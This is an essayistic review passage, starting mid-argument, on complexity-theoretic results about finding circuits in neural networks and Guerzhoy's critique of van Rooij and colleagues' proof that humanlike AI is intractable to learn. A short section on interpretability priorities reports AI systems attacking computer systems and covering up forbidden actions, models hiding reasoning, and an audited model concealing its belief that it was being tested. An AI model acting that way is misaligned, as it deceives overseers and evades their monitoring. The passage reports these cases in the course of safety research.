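This is weak evidence that good circuits are hard to find. Researchers had found these circuits by hand, so the flaws show that their searches were imperfect, but not that every fast search would be. The year circuit suggests the opposite, since Shi and colleagues halved it simply by ranking its connections and removing the least important first. The passes are also uncertain, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the test detects no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss one. They also warn that the circuits are sensitive to changes in the experimental setup.

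Worst-case analysis usually gives an upper limit on real difficulty, not a lower one, because a particular network may require far less work than the worst case.

The finding about weak activations, which came after the paper by Adolfi and colleagues, suggests that some cases are easier and that simply keeping the strongest activations can find a much smaller set that nearly preserves a model's average predictions. That set may still be far from minimal. Overall, the evidence is mixed, and little of it measures how hard the searches are. A better test would run the same precise query on trained networks of increasing size and record how quickly the required computation grows. Hadad and colleagues' method could help because it gives a lower limit on the size of the best circuit. Researchers could then see whether the gap between that limit and the size of the circuits found by fast searches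 widens as networks grow.

### Objections to applying the theorems

The proofs use networks that encode groups of friends or logical formulas, and no engineer would train such a network. A problem that covers every possible network will probably include some very hard cases, whatever language models are like.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers should find out what structure trained networks have and design algorithms that use it, because only such algorithms can have useful guarantees. This is good advice, but in giving it they concede that the theorems can't determine how hard it is to find circuits in a particular trained network. The theorems do rule out some simple explanations of why circuits might be easy to find in trained networks. For example, it isn't enough for a network to be shallow or have small weights. Worst cases would also matter more if someone built a network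 to hide a behavior, because they could try to create a hard case on purpose.

Satisfiability can be far easier in practice than in the worst case. Solvers handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, and theorists still can't fully explain why. Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi discuss this question in their 2020 chapter on the solvers' "unreasonable effectiveness". So NP-completeness alone is no reason to give up on a circuit query. But solvers that work on formulas from other fields may not work on formulas that describe a neural network's arithmetic.

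The hitting-set method of Hadad and colleagues provides some evidence from circuit discovery itself. Solvers can often handle the method's NP-hard step, but the method also has to find the groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. A network with 100 parts has 166,750 groups of at most three parts, and the verifier may have to check a large share of them.

Critics can also object that the theorems cover only multi-layer perceptrons. Adolfi and colleagues reply that transformers contain these perceptrons, so the results bear on any search for circuits of neurons in a transformer. That is a good reply for circuits of neurons, but many researchers look for circuits made of larger parts. Shi and colleagues, for instance, treated each attention head and each perceptron layer as one part, which gives GPT-2 small only 156 parts. These form about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets, too many to check one by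 one, but the theorems about neurons don't show whether this coarser search is intractable.

The theorems also require a circuit's output to match the network's exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a small difference. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying approximate outputs, which might make some queries easier. But a tolerance below 1 doesn't help when a network outputs only 0 or 1, because the match must still be exact. Allowing failures on a few inputs doesn't always help either. Adolfi and colleagues proved ablation hard to approximate using a network whose first layer is active whatever the input. Removing a given set of neurons from that network therefore changes the output on every input or on none.

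A more promising response is to train networks that are easier to interpret. Engineers designed the architectural improvements in the vision model studied by Cammarata to help deep layers learn, and the improvements happened to make the model easier to interpret too. Designing networks deliberately for interpretability might achieve more.

Finding out what a single neuron responds to was already one of the tractable queries. The hard ones concern combinations of neurons, and finding the right combination may remain hard even when each neuron is easier to interpret. Adolfi and colleagues propose comparing architectures by how much work it takes to explain them. Two papers that cite their results take a similar approach to other kinds of model. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) analyzes models that add up separate contributions from their inputs, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*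 (2025) analyzes models that combine the outputs of several smaller ones. Both come from the same research group as the work by Hadad and colleagues, and neither is about circuits in language models.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now focusing on work likely to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

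The main reasons are practical. Safety researchers need interpretability now to understand and catch misbehavior. They may also learn less from models' written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team also has to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

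Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but gives no reason based on complexity theory. The difficulty is consistent with the hardness results but doesn't confirm them, because a complete explanation might be too long for anyone to follow even if a computer could find it quickly.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move away from ambitious reverse engineering and toward problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Conmy, who led the work on automated circuit search, co-wrote it.

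### Choosing what to ask

Anthropic's team now has a tool for a more modest task than finding the circuit that produces a behavior. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

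An auditor can use this tool on one set of activations at a time, without searching through combinations of neurons. Its answers aren't guaranteed to be true, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

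Interpretability researchers can evidently find useful and feasible questions without complexity theory. But the theory can help when a method works poorly and it isn't clear whether to improve the method or change the question. Suppose an engineer finds and removes a circuit that produces an unwanted behavior, but the behavior continues. The engineer needs a different question rather than a better search algorithm. They asked which neurons are enough to produce the behavior, when they needed to know which ones to remove to stop it.

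Niels and Iván describe how this can happen. One part of a network does a job and suppresses a second part that could do the same job. The first part is sufficient by itself, but when the engineer removes it, the second takes over. Such backups occur naturally in transformers, including in the circuit that chooses "Mary". A perfect search for sufficient circuits could still return the first part alone.

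The engineer could instead ask for a necessary circuit, one whose removal no backup can make up for, but that query is intractable. The robustness query is feasible for a given input if the engineer can narrow the possible backups to a short list. If the behavior persists no matter which combination of parts on the list is removed, at least one cause must lie outside the list. If removing some combination stops the behavior, the engineer has found a set of parts to remove, at least for that input.

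## The claimed proof that humanlike AI is intractable to learn

Interpretability researchers study networks that engineers have already trained. In 2024, a group that included van Rooij and Adolfi applied complexity theory to the training itself. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, announced a proof that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". The proof works for the problem they define formally. But Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that this problem is much broader than learning to behave like a person, and the argument is convincing. ("AGI" is short for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's.)

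### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI by machine learning. Ingenia can repeatedly draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation with a behavior that a person might show in it. Informally, the task, called AI-by-Learning, is to use the samples to find an algorithm that behaves approximately as people do across different situations.

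Ingenia works under much better conditions than real engineers. The samples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias, whereas real training data come largely from the internet and often lack context. Real engineers also don't know exactly which situation led to which behavior. Ingenia can freely use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume, for the sake of argument, that cognition is a form of computation, so at least one suitable algorithm must exist, namely the one that generates people's behavior. They reason that if the task is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for everyone else.

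The theorem is about how hard it is to find a program. It holds even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so it is compatible with the Tractable Cognition thesis. It also doesn't imply that a humanlike AI cannot exist, because a program can be short and fast and still be hard to find.

Ingenia's task resembles that of Dr. Conjectura, the imaginary scientist in the work of Rich and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this theorem. Conjectura has to describe a function that fits every observation on a list, whereas Ingenia's program has to do well in new situations from the same source, and nobody needs to understand how it does so.

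### The condition for success

The formal version encodes situations and behaviors as strings of zeros and ones. Ingenia receives a whole number K and a way of sampling from D, and has to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), this algorithm must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

In words, A has to choose a humanlike behavior somewhat more often than random guessing would. The symbols have these meanings:

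- n measures the complexity of the situations. It is the maximum number of bits needed to describe one.
- s is a situation drawn at random from Dₙ, the human source limited to situations of that size.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s.
- B is the set of all possible behaviors, and |B| is how many there are.
- Bₛ is the set of behaviors that people might show in situation s, and |Bₛ| is how many there are. The formula treats this number as the same for every situation.
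- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat chance.
- δ(n) is the probability, given the luck of the sampling, that Ingenia's method finds such an algorithm.
- K represents the computer memory available for storing the program. Ingenia can raise K by buying more.

Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, but they must be non-negligible. A function f is non-negligible if there is a fixed number d such that f(n) is at least 1/nᵈ for all large enough n. So the margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but not exponentially fast.

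Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviors, and people might show any of 10 of them in a given situation. Random guessing then picks a humanlike behavior 1 percent of the time. If n is 1,000 and ε(n) is 1/n, the algorithm has to succeed only 1.1 percent of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n, Ingenia's method may fail to find such an algorithm 999 times out of 1,000. Van Rooij and colleagues set the requirements this low because they want to show that even a very poor imitation of human behavior is intractable to learn.

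They also assume little about the language in which Ingenia writes programs, only that it can express some simple class of systems, such as feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines. They think human cognition probably requires a more powerful language, but the proof doesn't need one.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of a whole number k and a way to sample strings of n bits, each with a label that is 0 or 1. One of two things is true, and the solver has to find out which:

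- Some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
- No program of length at most k, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the second case is tiny. If c is 1/2, it is about one in a million for 400-bit strings and about one in 10³⁰ for 10,000-bit strings. So in the second case, no program within the length limit does noticeably better than a coin toss.

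These two cases can be hard to tell apart, because labels that follow a rule can look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, for example if each label came from a cipher with a secret key. The NP-hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance follows from a proof that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022.

Now suppose someone had a fast learning method M that solves AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

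1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples from the source to get a program.
3. Test the program on new samples and count its correct predictions.
4. Repeat the previous two steps many times, and keep the program with the best score.
5. If this program does clearly better than a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

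For example, suppose that whenever a perfect program exists, M has a 1 percent chance of producing a program that is right 51 percent of the time. The probability that 500 runs all fail is then below 1 percent. Testing each program on 200,000 new samples is enough to distinguish 51 percent from 50. If no short program can beat a coin toss, the probability that any of the 500 programs scores above 50.5 percent by luck is about 0.2 percent.

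Because δ(n) and ε(n) are non-negligible, the required numbers of runs and tests grow only polynomially with n, so the whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and almost always correctly. If no fast procedure can do that, M cannot exist.

Since this procedure relies on random samples and has a small chance of error, P ≠ NP is not enough to rule it out. The proof has to assume that randomized procedures of this kind cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Theorists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that such procedures can solve in polynomial time. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes both assumptions as widely believed but unproven.

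Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up to situations of human-level complexity would necessarily take an astronomical amount of time or data. The proof does not establish this, because it rules out only polynomial-time methods.

The proof also depends on the limit on program length. Even when no program of length at most k beats a coin toss, a longer one might. A learning method that returned longer programs could do well in both cases, so its success would not help the solver tell them apart. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude a fast method whose programs are much longer than necessary, for example, the square of the shortest possible length. This gap matters because Ingenia can buy more memory and engineers don't insist on the shortest program that works. To exclude such methods, theorists usually rely on a stronger assumption from cryptography, that some functions are easy to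 compute but infeasible to invert.

### Where human behavior drops out

The argument begins with M as a method for learning human behavior, but the procedure runs M on strings and labels that have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy objects to this step because a method might learn human behavior well and still fail on these strings. The procedure would then give wrong answers to Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The switch is easy to miss because D stands for the human distribution in one problem and for the source of strings in the other.

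A reduction may start from an unnatural problem. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition", and Adolfi and colleagues' proofs about circuits start from groups of friends. But the circuit proofs turn each group of friends into a multi-layer perceptron, which is strange but still a network of the kind the circuit problem covers. A proof that human behavior is hard to learn would have to turn each source of strings into a source of human behavior, and van Rooij and colleagues' proof contains no such step.

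The proof works if M has to succeed on every distribution that some procedure can sample in polynomial time. The paper's appendix, as Guerzhoy quotes it, sets this requirement by saying that M must learn "regardless of the distribution D". But then AI-by-Learning is a misleading name for the general problem of learning from examples. Its intractability means only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, which Guerzhoy says has been well known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning theory.

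Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labeled with what it shows. The photographs replace the situations, and the labels replace the human behaviors. The proof uses no facts about people, so every step stays the same, and the conclusion becomes that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this successfully in 2012.

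Guerzhoy's second example is the task of learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for images of any size, yet the same substitution would "prove" it intractable. The example avoids an objection that a defender of the theorem could raise about ImageNet, which is that ImageNet is a single collection of limited size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as inputs grow.

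Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because Satisfiability is NP-complete. The formula might belong to an easy class, such as formulas with at most two variables in each clause.

Another problem with the low bar for success is that a program that has learned almost nothing can clear it on real human behavior. In the earlier example, random guessing is humanlike 1 percent of the time. If people might shrug in 5 percent of situations, a program that always shrugs is humanlike five times as often as random guessing. Ingenia could find this program in minutes by counting which behavior is most common in the samples. Human behavior is therefore easy to learn by the formal definition of success, although nobody would call the shrugging program humanlike. The bar is hard to clear only for distributions like those in Perfect-vs-Chance, where no behavior is especially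 common and the rule behind the labels is well hidden.

### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behavior intractable to learn, not that it is tractable. A better proof would have to overcome three barriers.

First, nobody has a mathematical definition of humanlike behavior, so a theorist can't prove that a reduction produces it. Guerzhoy suggests that researchers might be able to check this by experiment instead, but the result would no longer be a purely mathematical proof.

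Human behavior has a great deal of structure, so its variety doesn't justify treating it as almost arbitrary instead of defining it. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and the photographs people look at have regularities too. The requirement of efficient sampling leaves out nearly all of this structure. It admits sources that constantly produce ungrammatical strings no person would be likely to write. It also admits sources that use a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backward from the result. Such sources can be impossible to learn in practice, but nobody has shown that they arise naturally in human behavior.

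A theorist could instead look for human behavior that is hard to learn. People can compute a hash function by hand by following instructions, and perhaps any other algorithm too. Guerzhoy points out that working memory is limited, so people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. The calculation may become easy to learn if the training data include their notes, and may be hard for an uninteresting reason if the notes are left out. An extreme example is a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. Nobody can learn to predict the encrypted message without the key, but this is hardly a limitation of AI.

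People may also carry out only known algorithms, or ones close to them. Guerzhoy thinks learning would very likely be tractable if the training data contained code for all of these algorithms. Nobody has written code that reproduces human behavior in general, but code probably exists for the complicated calculations this repair would rely on.

Anyone who picks out a hard subset must also show that it is worth learning for its own sake. It can't represent human behavior as a whole, because the success condition averages over all situations. If hard calculations make up 1 percent of the situations, a program can get all of them wrong and still meet the condition by doing well enough on the other 99 percent.

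The remaining barrier is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions over others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, have a structure that suits photographs, which seems to be why they learn to classify such images so easily. Under the No Free Lunch theorems, no method is better than any other on arbitrary problems, but for any particular computable function, some method works well. Guerzhoy notes that this doesn't directly affect the existing proof, which covers arbitrary distributions. It is a problem for anyone trying to prove something about human behavior in particular.

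The difficulty is serious because Ingenia may use any method. One possible method ignores the samples and immediately prints the program that generates human behavior, which van Rooij and colleagues assume to exist. This method is useless in practice because nobody knows what it would have to print. But a problem is tractable if a fast procedure for it exists, whether or not anyone knows the procedure. So a single distribution generated by a fixed program cannot be intractable to learn in this sense. Repairing the proof would require defining a large family of distributions, such as the behavior of all the humanlike species that might have evolved.

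The way children learn is a less artificial example of a method that suits human behavior. They learn to behave like the people around them, partly by watching and listening. If the Tractable Cognition thesis is right, they do this tractably. Evolution has shaped their brains, which gives them a strong inductive bias, and they can act and ask questions as well as observe. Engineers may never find a method that works as well, but the proof gives no reason to think they can't.

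Guerzhoy also cites evolution as evidence against intractability, since it is a physical process that produced beings that speak. If producing such beings is intractable, Guerzhoy argues, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened, and it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. This argument is less persuasive than the objection to the proof. A problem that is intractable in general can still have easy instances, and evolution may have solved one of them. Evolution also didn't learn from samples of human behavior, so its success isn't direct evidence that Ingenia's task is tractable.

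### The best available defense

Guerzhoy's critique appeared as a preprint in 2024 and was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In 2026, van Rooij and Guest published a paper warning psychologists about AI, which prompted Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. In the paper, they still maintained that training AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable, and did not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

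Their original text offers grounds for a defense. The formal version of AI-by-Learning lists the distribution as part of the input, and the appendix requires M to succeed whatever that distribution is. On this reading, the problem doesn't change halfway through the proof. Ingenia knows only that some efficient process generates the data, so she needs a method that works for every such process. The restriction to efficient sampling is also reasonable, because if human cognition is tractable, people produce their behavior efficiently. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis of circuits in a similar way, pointing out that researchers know little about the networks they will encounter.

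This defense preserves the theorem, but the theorem then doesn't support the conclusion about humanlike AI. Engineers know much more about human behavior than the fact that an efficient process generates it. For example, they know that people speak languages with grammars and that nearby parts of a photograph tend to belong together, and they can choose learning methods accordingly. Even without such knowledge, the fact that no method works on every distribution would not imply that every method fails on the one they care about.

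Much can be learned efficiently even if some problems are hard in the worst case. Some theorists study a hypothetical world in which problems in NP are hard in the worst case but easy on average. They have shown that in such a world, for any fixed and efficiently sampled source of inputs, a fast method could learn every efficiently computable function of those inputs from examples. Nobody knows whether the real world is like this, but if it were, NP ⊄ BPP and the Ingenia Theorem could both still be true.

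A bolder defense would build on van Rooij and colleagues' remark that people with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function. If human behavior can include every computable function, perhaps a method that learns human behavior has to be able to learn anything. But people compute unfamiliar functions by following instructions. If the instructions are part of the situation, a program only has to learn to follow them, not learn each function separately. If the instructions are missing, the task is like predicting an encrypted message without the key. And a function that people could compute but almost never do hardly affects whether a program meets the success condition.

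Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions give them a "reliable lower-bound" on how hard it is to build humanlike AI from human data. This would follow if every difference between Ingenia's task and the real one made Ingenia's easier. Perfect data and a low bar for success make it easier. But as Guerzhoy points out, Ingenia's method also has to work on distributions that engineers will never face, which may make the task harder, so the result is not a reliable lower bound on the real task's difficulty.

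If NP ⊄ BPP, the theorem shows that every fast learning method sometimes fails to find a program within the length limit, even though an efficient one exists that predicts the data perfectly. The methods need not all fail on the same distribution. This result counters one argument that human-level AI is inevitable, namely that because human cognition is computation, any sufficiently powerful learning method with enough data will reproduce it in a reasonable time. The distributions in the proof are also produced by computation, and no fast method can learn all of them. An argument that machine learning will succeed on human behavior therefore has to rely on something more specific about human behavior or the learning method.

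## What the authors concluded about AI, and how those conclusions stand

Van Rooij and colleagues drew four conclusions about AI from their theorem. They argue that humanlike AI is not inevitable, and that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which resembles a mind only on the surface. They also argue that the performance of such systems cannot scale up to the human level, and that these systems mislead cognitive scientists who treat them as models of the mind. If Guerzhoy is right about the proof, the theorem supports none of these conclusions. Other arguments support some of them, however, and the last hardly depends on the theorem.

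### Inevitability

Some AI companies have announced that they are close to creating AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that building a humanlike AI amounts to searching for one among the possible programs. Anyone who calls success inevitable would therefore have to prove that there is a fast procedure that always finds such a program if one exists, and that they have this procedure. Van Rooij and colleagues say the theorem shows that nobody can prove this.

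Chess on boards of unlimited size is provably intractable, even without the assumption that P ≠ NP, yet a computer beat the world champion on the ordinary board in 1997. Forecasters could predict this from evidence that the programs kept improving and were already close to the champion's level, even without a procedure for perfect play.

The more modest claim, that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, is true without any theorem, and Guerzhoy accepts it.

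### Decoys

Engineers have limited time, so they produce every AI either with a fast method or by stopping a slow one early, and neither approach solves an intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AIs "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately". They extend this conclusion to models of single capacities, such as language or reasoning, because people can use each one in an unlimited range of situations. For example, a chess player can work out why an opponent left the room angrily, and later use the episode in a novel.

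This inference depends on the theorem holding for human behavior in particular. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AIs will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but this could be true even of an AI that rarely errs. If a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations. A program that went wrong in one out of every billion would still be wrong in about 10²⁹² of them, and nobody might ever see it fail. They add that current AIs don't meet even the theorem's low standard, although a program that responded to every situation with a shrug could meet it.

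They also argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly build and join all the pieces, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem supposedly rules out. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the theorem being correct.

The experimental evidence does not depend on the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies of speech recognition and of less common features of language, which found that AIs that had seemed humanlike differed from people. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that some abilities seemed to emerge in larger models only because of how researchers had chosen to measure performance.

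These are good reasons to doubt that the tested systems were humanlike, but they can't show that a system built in 2040 will fail the same tests. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike has not tested it critically enough. That rule would be reasonable if they had a sound proof, but without one it lets them dismiss any result that might count against them.

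### Scaling and the record since 2024

AI companies usually use "scaling" to mean training a larger model with more data and computing power. In the theorem, the complexity of the situations grows instead, and van Rooij and colleagues expect learning to be feasible only for trivially simple situations. They therefore call it a mistake to assume that AI performance will keep improving until it reaches the human level.

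AI systems have become much more capable since the authors wrote this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), these two versions of one language model designed three working electronic devices from scratch before their release, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that a computer can check.

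Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI would remain "off by light-years" however much it improved. If that was a forecast about what AI systems would be able to do, it was a poor one. What these systems have achieved doesn't refute the theorem, because each achievement is a single task, and intractability is about how the number of steps grows as situations get larger without limit. For the same reason, the theorem couldn't have been used to predict which tasks a model would manage, or when. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, still write that the sun will die out sooner than machine learning will produce AGI. The theorem doesn't imply any such date, because it doesn't give the number of steps, let alone years, for situations of any particular size.

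### Capable or humanlike

In van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, a program succeeds if it does what a person might do in the same situation, so the theorem is not about achievements like these. Very few people could solve an open problem in black hole physics, so a system that behaved like a typical person would fail at it, and solving it can even be a sign that a system has become less humanlike.

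But this reply limits what the proof can show. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition, as if one proof could cover both. A program can reach or exceed the human level at a task without imitating people, as chess programs do. Even a valid proof that imitating human behavior is intractable would therefore not show that AI systems can't do people's jobs, make scientific discoveries or become dangerous.

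Measuring how humanlike a system is requires a different kind of test. Suppose that 70 percent of people make the same mistake on a puzzle and the rest solve it. A system that always solves it gets a perfect mark but never does what most people do. A humanlike system would make that mistake about 70 percent of the time. Researchers would have to compare the system's whole pattern of answers, including the errors, with people's in situations that weren't in its training data. They could then make the task harder, for instance by adding noise to speech, and check whether the system and people start to fail at the same points.

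People also differ, so no system should have to match a group of people more closely than another group of people does. Researchers should choose the situations and the measure in advance, so that neither side can reject the test after seeing the result.

To test the scaling claim, researchers would also need to vary how complex the situations are. They could use longer conversations, or stories with more characters, and record how much more data and computing power a model needs to keep matching people equally well. If the requirement grew explosively, that would be evidence for van Rooij and colleagues' claim, whether or not their proof holds.

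In his taxonomy of arguments for skepticism about language models, Guerzhoy considers another standard, an extended Turing test in which nobody, including experts, can tell a machine's language from a person's in any context. He thinks that if a system ever reaches the human level, someone will demonstrate it before anyone can formally prove it. Passing such a test would be strong evidence of humanlike behavior, but it would not show whether the system produces sentences the way people do.

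### The objection from evolution

Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. But unlike flying pigs, human minds exist. A physical process produced them, so at least one such process is possible. The main text of the 2024 paper doesn't address this objection, but three of its six authors had already written about whether evolution could solve such a problem.

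Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, define a problem for evolution to solve. The input includes a set S of situations, a rule p for how the organism perceives them, the actions it can take, and a measure m, from 0 to 1, of how good an action is in a situation. It also includes a class of cognitive architectures, which are ways of choosing actions. The task is to find an architecture C in this class whose average result is good enough:

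(1/|S|) × Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v,

where the sum runs over all the situations s in S. The threshold v can demand the best possible result or something much more modest. The architecture's cost must also stay below a limit.

Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable for three architectures that psychologists had proposed for making thinking easy: a toolbox of simple heuristics, a large collection of specialized modules, and a mind that makes the best use of limited computing resources. The proofs start from the problem of choosing from a list of three-item groups so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group.

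By contrast, it is easy to evolve a mind that always chooses the best action by considering every possibility, because the program for this is short and stays the same however complicated the world is. But the organism then faces an intractable problem every time it has to act.

Rich and colleagues treat evolution as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection, without assuming that it has goals. They argue that random processes are subject to the same limits as other efficient procedures.

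A defender of the 2024 paper might use these results to argue that evolution's success is no reason to expect engineers to succeed, because evolution faced an intractable problem too. That would still leave evolution's success unexplained. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world must be "friendly" in some way, perhaps to evolution as well as to thinking, because it tends to present tasks that can be solved. They would also bet that evolution did only part of the work and left minds to put together their own strategies. They admit that this is not yet an explanation.

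However, Guerzhoy makes much the same point against the theorem. A problem can be intractable in general and still be easy in the cases that matter. If conditions in the world made the problem easy enough for evolution to produce minds, they may also make it easy enough for engineers to do so, and the theorem gives no reason to think otherwise.

Evolution is still a poor guide to how long this would take. It had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so its success doesn't show that engineers can do the same in a few decades. But engineers have examples to copy, which evolution lacked, because they can study human minds and learn from what people have written.

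Guerzhoy's more radical response is to doubt P ≠ NP rather than believe that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. But he also mentions how the unlikely event could have happened. In a large enough universe, minds might arise on very few planets, and anyone who wonders how minds arose must live on one of them. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence about how likely minds are to evolve.

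P = NP wouldn't explain much about evolution's success. It would mean that a fast algorithm exists for every problem in NP, but evolution would still have to be using one. If the world mostly presented evolution with easy instances of these problems, that would explain its success without requiring either an extraordinary accident or P = NP.

### Models that predict without explaining

The conclusion about cognitive science has the best independent support. Van Rooij and colleagues base it partly on the decoy claim, arguing that if AIs don't behave like people, psychologists who use them as models or as substitutes for experimental participants will get a distorted picture of the mind. But their other arguments would apply even if AIs imitated people perfectly.

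The researchers compare AI models to tide tables, according to Radboud University. People used such tables to predict the tides long before they knew that the moon causes them, but the tables don't explain the tides. Similarly, a system could predict everything people do without explaining why they do it.

Finding that parts of an AI correlate with brain activity doesn't solve this problem. Parts of a digital clock correlate with parts of an analog clock because both keep time, but the two clocks work differently. Even if a function has only ten possible algorithms and five ways to implement each, 50 theories fit the same behavior.

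Van Rooij and Guest add that doing well on a laboratory task isn't the same as having the capacity that psychologists use the task to study. A model of how people complete a reasoning test, for example, may not extend to how they reason about their lives.

These arguments are sound as warnings against a hasty inference, but they don't make AI models useless as evidence. Some of the 50 theories will predict different errors, or different effects of damage, and researchers can test those predictions. When two small networks learned to add on a clock face by different algorithms, interpretability researchers could tell the algorithms apart by examining the networks' internal workings.

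### AI as a source of theoretical tools

In the early decades of cognitive science, AI was partly a way of studying people. Herbert Simon wrote in 1983 that one of AI's two goals was to simulate human beings to find out how they work. Van Rooij and colleagues want to revive this older kind of AI without makeism, an assumption that they think ruined it. Makeists believe that a mind can be built on a computer and that building one would be enough to explain it. Some also believe that there is no other way to explain it.

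Simon had predicted in 1957 that machines would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1977, Wendy Lehnert made a more practical case for building programs. She argued that psychologists had no obvious experiment to explain how people answer a question as simple as "What's your name?", but they could write a program based on a theory and see where the program failed. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that such failures are informative, but they object to the hope that building programs will eventually produce a working mind.

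They reject makeism mainly because they think the theorem shows that nobody can build a mind in practice. A better reason is that building something isn't enough to explain it. Engineers have built language models that write essays and solve physics problems, but interpretability researchers still have to work out how the models do it. This objection would hold even if someone built a humanlike AI.

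Their alternative is to use the concepts of computer science without trying to build a mind. One example is tractability analysis, which researchers have applied to analogy. Computer simulations also remain useful as thought experiments. For instance, a psychologist can damage a simulated network to learn whether such damage could produce a certain pattern of errors. The result can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that it is the one in people's heads.

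Van Rooij and colleagues say that this work is slow and that automating it cannot speed it up. Guest and van Rooij (2025), in *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists*, likewise warn psychologists against leaving their programming, writing and theorizing to AI. They worry, among other things, that scientists will lose skills or never acquire them, and this worry doesn't depend on complexity theory.

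Van Rooij and Guest's claim that automation is impossible depends on proofs that finding theories is intractable, including the one about Dr. Conjectura. But those proofs apply to human scientists as well, so if people can sometimes find good theories despite them, the proofs don't show that machines can't. The problems Anthropic reports are in black-hole physics, not psychology, but they show that AI can already contribute to theoretical work in at least one science.

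Many psychologists are more optimistic about AI. Van Rooij and Guest's paper appeared in a special issue of *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human and Machine Intelligence* lists building models of mental processes among the uses of AI that the issue's 11 articles discuss. Wilka Carvalho and Andrew Lampinen argued in 2025 that progress in AI lets cognitive scientists study behavior in more natural situations, with models that can handle them. Like van Rooij and Guest, they worry that theories based on simple laboratory tasks won't generalize. But Carvalho and Lampinen see trained networks as part of the solution, if researchers then work out the principles behind what the networks do.

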